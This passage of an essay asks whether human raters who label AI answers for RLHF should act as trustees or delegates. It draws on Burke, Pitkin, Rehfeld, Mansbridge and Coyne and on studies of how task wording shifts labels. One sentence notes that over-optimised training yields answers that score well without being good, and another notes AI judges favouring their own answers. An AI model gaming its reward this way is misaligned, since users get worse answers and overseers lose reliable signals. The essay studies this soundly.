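# Trustees or delegates: whose judgement should human raters apply when they give feedback to AI?

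## How human ratings train a model, and what trustees and delegates are

Human raters label, score or compare the answers of AI systems, and developers use their ratings to train and test those systems. Much of the work consists of preference pairs, which are two answers to one prompt with a label marking the better one. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current edition September 2026), gives two answers that could make up such a pair, both for a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One is blunt advice to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other begins with sympathy, recommends one quick practice run and ends with reassurance that it is fine to rest.

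Suppose the rater prefers the blunt answer, but the developer's guidelines ask for warmth towards anxious users. The rater can apply the guidelines and mark the warm answer, or report a personal preference and mark the blunt one. If many raters face the same choice, their decisions will affect the finished system. Political theorists have long argued over a similar question about elected representatives. A trustee acts on their own judgement of what is good for the people they represent, while a delegate acts on those people's instructions or expressed wishes. Edmund Burke made the best-known argument for the trustee in *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774).

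### From a comparison to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such labels to train an AI system. It goes back to work by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes their procedure as a loop of collecting comparisons of the system's recent behaviour, fitting a reward model to them, and training the system on the reward model. Christiano's raters compared fragments of an agent's behaviour. Developers later adopted the method for chat systems, where raters compare written answers.

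A developer starts with a language model that can already respond to a user's question. The model produces two answers to a prompt and a rater picks one, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Raters compare answers because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert adds, in the chapter on preference data, that the chosen answer need not be good. Both may be wrong, in which case the label records only which is less wrong.

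Rating scales vary. In Anthropic's early work on its assistant Claude, a rater held a conversation with the model and compared two possible replies on an eight-point scale, which ran from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other and had no midpoint for a tie. Anthropic trained the reward model only on which reply the rater preferred, so a weak preference counted as much as a strong one.

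Commercial raters usually follow rules. After a developer hires a data vendor, the two agree on instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents with corner cases and priorities. OpenAI published the instructions it used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A task that looks like a simple question about preference may therefore come with many pages on what the developer considers a good answer.

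The labels next become a table in which each row holds a prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer. If several people rated the same pair, the developer can keep a row for each of them or take the majority's choice. The developer then fits a reward model to the table: a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. The usual link between those numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

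P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. The rewards r_A and r_B are the numbers that the reward model gives to the two answers, and exp is the exponential function (e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets). The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another answer to the same prompt. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is about 73 per cent, and if higher by 2, about 88 per cent.

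Fitting a reward model means inferring rewards from the raters' choices. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives the loss, the quantity that training minimises, as the average of −log P(winner preferred to loser) over all rows. If the model scores the winner 2 above the loser, the row adds 0.13 to the total before averaging. If it scores the winner 2 below the loser, the row adds 2.13, and training adjusts the model to reduce that. If seven raters in ten choose A and three choose B, the best fit puts A's reward about 0.85 above B's. The gap would be the same if all ten found the answers close and each chose A seven times out of ten.

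In the last step, the AI system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The developer usually adds a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward is only a proxy for what people want, and training that optimises too hard for a proxy produces answers that score well without being good. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the system directly on the pairs. Developers may repeat the process many times, with new pairs from the newer model. Meta, for example, collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

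Neither the formula nor the loss has a term for the rater or the rater's instructions, so the arithmetic is the same whatever raters were asked to do. The reward model learns to predict what the guidelines favour if the labels follow guidelines, and what those particular raters like if the labels record personal preference. Whose judgement the rewards reflect therefore depends on what the developer asked raters for.

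### What people still rate

In the first years of RLHF only people could do this work reliably, but language models can now do it too. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model receives two answers and a principle from a written list, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Since late 2024 developers have also increasingly used rubrics, lists of criteria for a single prompt, which an AI grader applies to each answer. Lambert reproduces one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The grader has to check whether there are exactly five, whether each comes from a different culture and period, and whether the answer conveys intrigue, which is harder to measure. Language models often write the rubrics too.

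Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI label costs less than a cent.

People still do part of the work, which Lambert reviews by type of data in *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject. Models now write most of the example answers that developers use in the first stage of training. Academic studies find that AI preference labels perform comparably to human ones, yet the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. AI judges do much of the scoring when developers evaluate a system, but people still have to supply labels for checking the judges. Some studies that he cites got the best results by sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. Ordinary users also contribute when an application shows them two replies or a thumbs-up button, though companies differ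 in whether they train on those clicks or only use them to compare models.

It is not publicly known how much of the feedback for the newest systems comes from humans, and Lambert calls the balance unknown. Part of his evidence that human feedback matters is how the industry behaves, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers directly after the one on training data, which suggests that paid people still help train its models.

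Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, whereas AI labels are consistent but have systematic errors, such as AI judges' tendency to favour their own answers. If this is roughly right, a developer who wants written principles applied evenly can get that from a model for under a cent. A human opinion on a hard case is harder to get, and a developer who pays one to ten dollars for it needs a reason to ask the rater to set it aside. One possible reason is to check an AI grader, since human labels are of little use for that unless the raters apply the same rules as the grader.

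### Burke at Bristol

Burke had sat in the House of Commons since 1765 for Wendover, a borough whose voters were tenants of his patron, Lord Verney. In 1774 Verney ran short of money and could not nominate him again. Two Bristol merchants put Burke's name forward after the poll in their city had opened, and he won one of its two seats in a close contest. Henry Cruger, a more radical Whig, easily won the other. Cruger had earlier declined to stand with Burke because their political principles differed.

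On 3 November 1774, when the poll closed, Cruger spoke first and raised the topic of instructions. He apparently held that voters may tell their member how to vote and that the member must obey, though Burke's speech only paraphrases his position, with the qualification "if I understand him rightly". Burke said he wished Cruger had left the subject alone, then answered him.

Burke thought a representative should live in close and open communication with his constituents, give great weight to their wishes, and always put their interest before his own. But he also thought a representative should not give up his own judgement. In Burke's words, "Your Representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgement", and he betrays the voters if he sacrifices it to their opinion. The argument depends on distinguishing the constituents' interest, which is what is in fact good for them, from their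 opinion about what is good, which may be mistaken or hasty.

Cruger had said that a member's will should be subservient to the voters' will. Burke agreed that the voters' will should prevail if government were a matter of will. But he thought government was a matter of reason, in which people should hear the arguments before they decide. Under binding instructions, the voters decide before the members deliberate, and they may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments.

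Burke also argued that Parliament was a deliberative assembly of one nation, whose members should seek the good of the whole, rather than a congress of ambassadors who each defend one party's interest against the rest. A man elected by Bristol was therefore a member of Parliament, not a member of Bristol. This does not follow from the point about reason and will, because someone could think that a member should use his own judgement but use it for Bristol alone. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld has since treated whose judgement a member should use and whose good he should seek as separate questions.

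Burke's concession about will matters as much for ratings as his conclusion does. An anxious speaker's preference for a blunt or a warm answer seems to be a matter of inclination, so by Burke's own reasoning the speaker's wishes should settle which answer is better. But whether an answer gives the right dose of a medicine is a matter of judgement, and a rater who has looked up the dose is better placed to decide than one who has not.

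Burke told Bristol's electors that he thought a dispute between them over instructions was hardly possible, but they came to disagree over several issues, including trade with Ireland. By 1780 he had caused so much discontent that he clearly could not win again. He withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat from another patron, Lord Rockingham, which he held until he retired in 1794. The editor of the Econlib text of Burke's speech believes that Burke was right on the issues and his constituents were wrong. Even so, Bristol's voters could end a trusteeship they disliked, though they could not keep Burke out of Parliament.

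### The case for the delegate

A delegate follows the expressed preferences of constituents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. The entry associates this view above all with James Madison, who described representative government as the delegation of government to a small number of citizens elected by the rest. Madison also warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". His warning points to a weakness in Burke's speech, which assumes that a member has mature judgement and an enlightened conscience. For protection, Madison relied on a large and varied population, with representatives who respond to its different preferences.

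The case for delegates can go further than Madison took it. Constituents know their own circumstances and have to live with the results. A representative who claims to know their interest better than they do may be passing off his own interest or prejudices as theirs, which is hard for them to prove. An instruction gives them something definite to hold him to. Burke's complaint about distance also loses force once constituents can follow a debate as it happens. But a delegate cannot change position in response to a new argument, or accept an unforeseen compromise, without going back to ask his constituents.

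Hanna Pitkin, whose book *The Concept of Representation* (1967) set many of the terms of the modern debate, called this the mandate-independence controversy. She thought both sides were right about what "representation" means, because the representative must really act, yet the people he represents must in some sense act through him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her answer was that the representative should promote the interest of the principal (the person or group he acts for) while staying responsive to the principal's wishes, so that the principal does not object to what he does. Pitkin admitted that the representative's judgement and the principal's wishes will still sometimes conflict, and that the representative must then fail as either a trustee or a delegate.

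### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, drew a related distinction for people who label text. In prescriptive annotation, all raters apply the one view set out in the guidelines, while in descriptive annotation they report their own views. The researchers favour neither approach, but they warn that a developer who never chooses between them ends up with data that neither applies one view consistently nor shows how views differ. In their small experiment, detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement among raters.

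*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies Burke's distinction to AI systems that act for their users. Raters face the choice earlier, when they produce the labels that shape such systems. The instructions in their guidelines come from the developer, and the users who will read the answers have given none, so prescriptive annotation is not equivalent to the delegate's role, nor descriptive annotation to the trustee's.

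## Whom a rater acts for

A rater who likes the blunt answer to the panicking speaker, but marks the warm one because the developer's guidelines require it, is clearly the developer's delegate. If the users are the principal instead, the same rating is part of a trusteeship, because none of them asked for warmth. The developer judged that warmth is good for anxious people, and the rater was one of the people who carried out that judgement.

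A rater who chooses the blunt answer because they personally like it is no easier to classify. If the developer collects such labels to give people what they want, the rater resembles a delegate, because each label conveys a small part of what the public wants. But the rater has no instructions from the public and has consulted nobody, which is more like a trustee. The rater may not be a representative at all. Someone who states a personal preference is more like a voter than a member of Parliament, and may be one of several hundred people in a sample.

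Political theorists have found the same ambiguity in public forums. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Warren distinguishes citizens who take part in a formal decision on their own behalf from lay citizens who represent others. His example of lay representatives is the Citizens' Assembly of British Columbia, whose unelected members had to assess and design an electoral system for the province. Raters can also act for themselves or represent others without knowing which they are doing.

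### Three questions inside the old distinction

In an article of 2009, Rehfeld argued that the words "trustee" and "delegate" each combine the answers to three separate questions:

- Aims: does the representative seek the good of all, or the good of a part?
- Source of judgement: does the representative rely on their own judgement, or on somebody else's?
- Responsiveness: how far do possible sanctions, usually the loss of the next election, affect what the representative does?

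The usual trustee seeks the good of the whole nation, relies on their own judgement and worries little about re-election, while the usual delegate seeks the good of the district, follows the district's judgement and worries a good deal about re-election. Responsiveness is a matter of degree, but if we count it as either high or low, each of the three questions has two answers, which gives eight types, and the usual trustee and delegate are only two of them. A member who thinks independently but only about Bristol's advantage belongs to one of the other six. So does a member who wants the good of the nation but lets a party leader decide what that is.

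None of the three answers settles who has the authority to decide, and Rehfeld points out that this makes two roles possible that sound contradictory, the instructed trustee and the independent delegate. Voters who can bind their member could order him to use his own judgement for the good of the nation, which would make him an instructed trustee. A member whom nobody can bind may still choose to vote as his district wishes, which would make him an independent delegate. There are raters of both kinds. A developer that tells its raters to ignore the company's views and pick whatever they think is best for the reader has instructed them to be trustees. An ordinary app user who sees two replies and picks the one most other users would probably want is an independent delegate.

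Rehfeld wrote mainly about lawmakers, but he claims that the three distinctions apply to any decision maker, including those outside elections and outside democracies. For raters, "all" can mean everyone whom the finished system affects, and "a part" can mean the developer, one community or the rater alone. The usual sanction is loss of paid work. On that reading, each of the eight types has at least a possible rater:

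| Whose good | Whose judgement | Response to sanctions | A rater of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Own | Low | Member of a public panel who decides what is best for everyone, with no review (the usual trustee) |
| All | Own | High | Pharmacist who judges whether a dose is safe, and loses work if a colleague finds errors |
| All | Another's | Low | Volunteer who applies published safety rules, with nobody checking |
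| All | Another's | High | Contractor who applies safety rules meant to protect the public, under regular checks |
| A part | Own | Low | App user who picks the reply they like |
| A part | Own | High | Paid rater who reports a preference, but loses work for disagreeing with the developer |
| A part | Another's | Low | Rater who estimates what one community would say, with no survey to compare |
| A part | Another's | High | Contractor who applies the developer's style guide, under regular checks (the usual delegate) |

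Some of these placements are debatable. A contractor who applies safety rules may care only about the fee, in which case the aim belongs to whoever wrote the rules. If the community is the whole public, the rater who estimates its view belongs under "all" rather than "a part". Still, the table helps show that the distinction between prescriptive and descriptive annotation concerns only the source of judgement. A developer that has chosen between them still has to decide whose good its raters should seek and how much they should have to worry about losing work.

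The three answers are logically independent, but less so in practice. A rater who loses work for disagreeing with the developer will probably learn to guess what the developer wants, and the labels then no longer reflect the rater's own judgement.

### Choosing people who already agree

A developer can also get the labels it wants through its choice of raters, without threatening anyone. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2009), contrasts two ways of getting a representative to do what the principal wants. On the sanctions model, the principal and the representative have conflicting interests, so the principal watches the representative closely, rewards good behaviour and punishes bad. On the selection model, the principal looks for someone who already has their own reasons to do what the principal wants, and the effort put into choosing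 saves effort on supervision.

Selected representatives must still account for what they do, mainly by giving reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge's example of a one-way account is the US Supreme Court's written opinions. In a two-way account, principal and representative question each other to find out whether they still agree. Mansbridge thinks real relationships always mix selection with sanctions.

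Mansbridge (2011) replied to Rehfeld in *Clarifying the Concept of Representation*, proposing to replace the trustee with the selection model, in which voters choose, and when necessary replace, what she calls gyroscopic representatives, who look within themselves for guidance, rely on their own judgement and respond little to sanctions. She also thought that Rehfeld paid too much attention to the characteristics of individual representatives, and argued for also studying their relationship with constituents and the wider system, which includes unelected representatives. Rehfeld (2011) answered in *The Concepts of Representation* that a concept is more useful when it emphasises one side of a relationship at a time. He added that failing to find examples of a type is no reason to reject it.

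Mansbridge seems right that raters' individual traits leave something out. To know whom a rater acts for, we also need to know how the rater was selected. Suppose two people each report their own view of what is good for users, without any checks. The developer hired the first because their taste matches its own, and drew the second by lot from its users. Rehfeld's three questions have the same answers for both, yet the developer's judgement enters the data through the first rater, even though it gave that rater no guidelines.

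Rehfeld's point about empty categories is somewhat relevant to raters too, perhaps more than to legislatures. Political scientists mostly study representatives who already hold office, but developers design the roles that raters fill, so they could use a type that nobody has tried in their next project.

Mansbridge's idea of accountability is harder to apply to raters. A preference label contains no reasons, so a rater who only produces labels gives no account to anyone. A developer can ask for a written explanation with each label, but that makes the rater accountable to the developer. The users, who might be the principal, would not normally read it.

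### Standing for people by resembling them

A rater who reports a personal preference still does not fit well. Pitkin's account has room for this rater because it covers four kinds of representation, and acting for people is only one of them. Formalistic representation concerns how representatives gain their position and how constituents can remove them. Symbolic representation depends on whether people accept someone as standing for them. Substantive representation, or acting for people, depends on what the representative does in their interest. In descriptive representation, a person or body stands for a group by resembling it, and is judged by how accurate the resemblance is.

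A sample of raters can represent the public by resembling it, which no single rater can do. If a developer recruits a thousand people whose ages, incomes and opinions match those of the public, each member contributes to that resemblance only by answering as the person they are. A member who instead considers what would be good for everyone, or tries to work out what the developer would like, makes the sample less representative. A preference rater in such a sample should therefore be neither a trustee nor a delegate.

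Pitkin objected that descriptive representation left "no room for representation as accountability", and held that constituents should choose representatives for what they do rather than what they look like. Her objection applies well to raters. If a rater's whole task is to report their preferences honestly, one can blame them for carelessness or dishonesty, but hardly for preferring blunt answers.

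Other theorists value resemblance more, though some of their reasons apply to raters better than others. Anne Phillips argued that members of excluded groups raise interests that everyone else has overlooked. This applies easily to raters. For example, a rater who uses a wheelchair may notice that a travel answer sends its reader up three flights of stairs. Phillips also argued that people gain confidence from seeing someone like themselves in office, but this can hardly happen with raters, because the public never sees them. Iris Marion Young warned that resemblance in one respect can hide differences in another. In her example, a Latino representative might speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. Similarly, raters whom a developer matches to the public only on age and sex may still differ from the public in other traits.

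Many raters do not belong to a matched sample, yet developers may still treat their preferences as those of users in general. The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls people in this position informal representatives, meaning that an audience treats them as speaking for a group although no election or systematic procedure selected them. Some do not know that anybody treats them this way. A rater who clicks on the blunt answer may think they are reporting only their own taste, while the developer takes the choice as information about its users. Salkin insists that such treatment is not authorisation, so the rater gains influence over the system without the users' permission to speak for them.

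### Extension, evidence and authority

When a developer disagrees with a rater's label, it can change its mind, correct the label or accept it anyway. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, which differ most clearly in how the developer should respond to such a disagreement.

On the extension model, raters extend the designers' beliefs or preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. The rater's task is to answer as the designers would. If the designers think a label is wrong, they have no reason to keep it.

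On the evidence model, a label is evidence that something is true, and designers who ignore it are irrational. It can be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, which requires the rater to have knowledge or expertise. It can also be evidence about what a community believes or prefers, in which case the rater may be a good observer of the community or just part of a representative sample of it.

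On the authority model, a label gives the designers a reason to act even if it does not persuade them. That reason comes from who the raters are, whereas the strength of evidence would depend on what they report. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone rater has this authority. He thinks a group can have it if the group is a random or representative selection of the population and the designers have consented to its authority. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions are more than advice.

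Coyne argues that raters can have authority over the company that set up the process, just as independent agencies sometimes supervise the governments that created them. This is a reply to the objection that raters answer to the company and so cannot have authority over it. A company could choose the question and the method of counting votes, then leave the decision to the raters. The comparison shows that this is possible but may make it look easier than it is, because an independent agency is usually backed by law, whereas a company can often dissolve a panel of raters after one unwelcome decision. Coyne also concedes that designers seldom consent explicitly, so outsiders have to infer consent from how a project treats its raters.

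Pitkin's objection about accountability is more serious for the authority model than for the evidence model. Respondents to an opinion poll do not need to be accountable to anyone, because they only inform the people who decide later. A panel that makes the decision itself is like a legislature, but the public cannot vote its members out in the way that Bristol's voters could have removed Burke. Coyne relies here on philosophers who defend choosing political representatives by lot, so his case for the authority model is no stronger than theirs.

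### One pair and four raters

The blunt and warm answers from the presentation example are enough to distinguish these roles. Suppose a developer shows both answers to four people and asks each a different question.

The policy rater answers the question "Which best fits company policy?", one of Coyne's examples of wording that suggests the extension model. The guidelines require warmth towards anxious users, so this rater chooses the warm answer, regardless of personal taste or any opinion about what calms people down.

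The interests rater has to judge which answer will do this user more good. This rater has coached nervous speakers for years and believes several rehearsals help them more than reassurance does. The blunt answer recommends practising a few times and the warm one only once, so the rater chooses the blunt one. In Coyne's terms the label is evidence about a fact, and in Burke's terms the rater is a trustee for the user.

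The preference rater only has to say which answer they like better. They find sympathy from a machine irritating, so they choose the blunt answer. The status of that label depends on more than the question they were asked. Coyne allows that asking only for a preference can invite raters to exercise authority, but that requires a representative group of raters and a developer that has agreed to be bound by their choices. Without both, the label is at best a small piece of evidence about what people like.

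The community rater has to estimate which answer most people would prefer. They mark the warm answer because they think most people want kindness the night before a presentation, though they might choose the blunt one for themselves. This label is evidence about the community's view, and the rater acts as an observer of other people.

Each answer therefore gets two votes. If the developer pools the four labels, the reward model's best fit for this pair gives both answers the same reward. This treats the answers as equally good, although none of the four raters judged them so on the question they were answering.

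The raters would also change their minds for different reasons. If the developer rewrote its guidelines to require brevity instead of warmth, the policy rater would switch to the blunt answer and the others would have no reason to change. The vote would then be three to one for the blunt answer, and the best fit would put its reward about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) above the warm answer's. A trial in which repeated rehearsal kept speakers awake all night would give only the interests rater a reason to switch. A survey in which most people chose the blunt answer would give only the community rater a reason to switch. None of this would have to change the preference rater's choice, because that rater could still find the warm answer irritating.

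For the same reason, the developer cannot correct all four raters in the same way. It can tell the policy rater that they have misread the guidelines. It can show the interests rater better evidence about rehearsal, or show the community rater a survey, but it would have to listen if either of them had better evidence than its own. It can do little to correct the preference rater, who is reporting their own taste.

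### Which roles a developer can combine

Coyne asks whether a single judgement, for example that an answer is harmful, can play more than one of his three roles. He calls combining authority and extension "flatly inconsistent". Raters with authority represent the public independently of the designers' wishes. If a developer picks raters who agree with it, trains them on its own worked examples and overrules them when they deviate, it has removed the independence their authority depends on.

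Juries and legislatures have authority while working under rules set by others, but the rules and the authority concern different questions. A judge instructs jurors on the law and leaves the verdict to them, and a constitution limits what a legislature may do without taking away its authority. A developer could similarly forbid illegal answers by rule and let a public panel choose the tone. Coyne's view allows this. He accepts that a rater's authority can have limits, and recommends that developers divide rating into separate dimensions with a suitable process for each. He also describes Constitutional AI as a division of labour, in which the designers choose the principles and the language model supplies evidence about what the words mean and when they apply. His claim therefore looks sound if it concerns one question at a time, but too strong if it means that raters with authority can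 never work under a developer's rules.

Another possible counterexample is a developer who wants the public to decide, since a panel that follows the public would also be carrying out the developer's wishes. If the developer can still overrule the panel, the panel is only giving it evidence of what the public wants. If the developer has given up that right, the panel has authority, and the developer's opinion about the answer no longer counts. Neither case is a mixture. Rehfeld's instructed trustee is coherent for a similar reason. A developer can order raters to decide for themselves, as long as it does not also tell them what to decide.

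According to Coyne, combining extension and evidence is also usually inconsistent, because the rater would be following two competing standards. He makes an exception for designers who themselves want to follow an outside standard, such as the facts or the community's view. They should choose raters who are good at tracking that standard, whether or not those raters think like the designers.

This exception may cover a large share of ordinary rating. A developer presumably wants the correct dose marked as correct, whatever its staff believe about the drug. Burke's distinction between interest and opinion applies here, with the developer as the principal. A pharmacist who departs from a mistaken example in the guidelines goes against the developer's opinion to serve its interest, and so acts as its trustee.

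Even when raters and the developer both want only the truth, raters should use their own judgement only where they are likely to know better than the developer. If the developer has already consulted pharmacists, for example, a rater without medical training will be right more often by following the guidelines than by departing from them.

The combination causes trouble when a developer has not decided which standard it wants. In the presentation example, warmth may be the company's house style or its guess about what helps anxious people. The coach should be able to overturn a guess, but the coach's years of experience are irrelevant to the label if warmth is house style. A rater who has only the sentence "be warm to anxious users" cannot tell which the developer meant.

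Coyne finds authority and evidence the easiest to combine, because people can accept a judgement both for being correct and for coming from someone entitled to make it. But raters might feel that they cannot seek the truth and represent their constituents at once. To resolve this, he suggests an idea from the philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to juries. People have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are selected at random.

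One of the two reasons can still apply when the other doesn't. Suppose that a randomly chosen panel of users votes for the warm answer, and a good trial then shows that the blunt one helps speakers more. The trial outweighs the vote as evidence, but the vote still binds the developer if the panel has authority. The developer can consistently believe that the panel was wrong and comply anyway, as people do with juries. Complying is much harder to accept when the vote is about doses of medicine. If the panel voted for a dangerous dose, few people would think that the developer had any good reason to let its system recommend it. The combination therefore seems to suit questions on which a wrong decision does limited harm.

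Comparing raters to jurors also overstates how much raters deliberate. Jurors hear evidence from both sides and discuss it before they decide, which is close to what Burke wanted from Parliament, whereas a rater typically works alone when labelling a pair of responses.

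## How the wording of the task changes the labels

A rater who works alone learns which role to play mainly from the instructions on the screen. Several research teams have tested how much those instructions matter by giving different people the same items with different wording. They found large differences in the labels between questions that a developer might treat as equivalent. Most of the teams used social media posts or photographs instead of chatbot answers, so their results apply to preference pairs only by analogy.

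### Personal feelings and written criteria

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every rater label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
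| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The descriptive group's prompt asked raters to ignore what other people might find hateful. The prescriptive group's prompt asked for objective judgements and told raters to ignore their own feelings. The control group had a one-sentence definition that counted a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted either a protected group or a person for belonging to one.

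Average agreement is how often two raters in a group gave a post the same label. Fleiss' kappa corrects this for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. For the descriptive group, the two figures in the table imply that chance agreement was about 67 per cent, which is high because the raters used one label much more often than the other. If two people each picked the more common label 80 per cent of the time at random, they would agree on 68 per cent of posts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The group's agreement of 73.9 per cent is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

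The control group's raters answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but they agreed with each other as little as the raters who reported their personal feelings. The posts that divided raters did not differ systematically between the control group and the personal-feelings group. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with little guidance tend to apply their own views. If that is right, a developer who asks whether an answer is harmful "by our standards", and explains the standards in one sentence, may think its raters are acting as delegates when they are giving their own opinions.

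The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the guidelines, because the control prompt also left out the request to ignore personal feelings. That request probably made little difference by itself, since raters who set their feelings aside still need another basis for their ratings, but a fourth group could have tested this.

High agreement also doesn't mean that the labels are correct. Raters who carefully followed a guideline that no post is ever hateful would have agreed on all 200 posts. The experiment measured only whether raters applied the same view. A developer needs that consistency if it wants raters to act as its delegates, but a kappa of 0.78 doesn't show what the public finds hateful.

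The researchers deliberately chose difficult material. The 200 posts, drawn from a larger collection, had each split three earlier raters two to one. Each group had ten men and ten women because the researchers expected the sexes to disagree. The two groups with little guidance would probably have agreed more often on clearer posts, leaving less room for guidelines to improve agreement.

Guidelines may raise agreement less for chatbot answers than they did for these tweets. The raters gave a yes or no to each tweet, which was at most 140 characters long. Two long chatbot answers can differ in accuracy, tone and length at once, so guidelines for comparing them have to specify which difference matters most.

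Wording can affect the finished system as well as the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned raters to five versions of a task on hate speech and offensive language, then trained separate language models on the labels from each version. The share of posts that raters marked as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and so did the models' performance and predictions.

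Replacing people with AI raters may not remove the problem. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, all of them defensible. The definitions of hate speech and offensive language stayed the same throughout, but the designs differed in choices such as whether to ask for a confidence score along with the label. The models' labels were reliable but depended on the design.

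### Facts and rules

A developer with written criteria can ask raters whether an item breaks a rule, or ask only whether the item has the features that the rule forbids and then work out the violations itself. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the two methods give different results, although logically they should give the same one.

The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and a set of guidelines for an online forum. Each one forbade three features. A school meal, for instance, broke the policy if it was high in sugar, contained a significant amount of fried food, or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. The researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments for each set of rules, and 20 raters labelled each item in each condition. Raters in the factual condition said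 whether each feature was present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a rater ticked any of the three. Raters in the rule condition saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then said which features were present.

The factual condition produced more violations under all four sets of rules. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Gaps of that size can reverse a decision. For example, if 55 per cent of raters tick at least one forbidden feature of a meal but only 40 per cent say that it breaks the policy, a majority vote bans the meal under the first wording and allows it under the second.

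The effect varied widely across items. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5 per cent for comments to 37.8 per cent for meals. Among meals whose features had divided the raters, it was 63 per cent.

Part of the gap could arise because raters who answer more questions have more chances to tick a feature by mistake. If the risk is 5 per cent for each of three questions, the risk of at least one mistake is about 14 per cent. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because raters in the rule condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

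Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations, including that the rule gives raters context, since an outfit can show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. They told another group of raters what setting the features were meant for, but the labels still differed significantly from those in the rule condition. For forum comments, the added context increased the share of items with a significant difference from about 4 to 10 per cent. In smaller tests, the order in which raters judged the violation and the features made no significant difference, nor did asking whether items complied with the rule instead of whether they broke it.

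The researchers suggest that people give the item the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations, because wrongly finding a violation may harm another person, whereas misdescribing a photograph is only a factual mistake. This fits the pet code, since a tenant could lose their dog over a violation. It fits the meal policy less well, because banning a plate of chips does little harm, yet the gap for meals was about as large. The study did not test the idea directly, and all of its 3,373 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so other groups may be more or less lenient.

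The researchers then trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them on new items with labels from the rule condition. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. Their accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding 20 to 40 per cent noise to the labels or removing 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For forum comments, changing the labels improved accuracy by about 5.5 per cent, compared with about 2.1 per cent from changing to a larger model.

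These figures are based on the assumption that the raters' direct judgement is correct. A head teacher who meant the meal policy strictly could object that the raters were too lenient, and that the factual labels match the policy as written. Balagopalan and colleagues call it an open question which procedure is correct when the facts are ambiguous. The disagreement resembles the one between Burke and Cruger, because a rater asked only to apply a rule seems to add a personal view of how bad a false accusation would be. A developer that wants strict delegates may therefore prefer to ask raters about features, and one that wants its rules applied with some leniency may prefer to ask about violations.

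Rubrics also break a general standard into a checklist, so they might produce harsher scores than a single question about whether an answer is acceptable. But they could instead produce more lenient scores, because many rubrics list qualities that an answer should have rather than features that it must avoid.

Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for answers to factual questions, not for reports of personal opinion. They class both of Röttger's approaches as descriptive because raters in both judge what a post is rather than whether it violates a policy. That seems debatable, since deciding whether a post meets detailed criteria for hate speech is close to applying a rule.

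### Predicting what other people think

Raters in Röttger's descriptive group had to disregard other people's reactions, but a developer may want to know those reactions and hope that raters can report them. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, tested whether raters can do this for US politics. They showed raters comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, asked them how offensive they found each comment, and then asked how offensive people of other political affiliations would find it.

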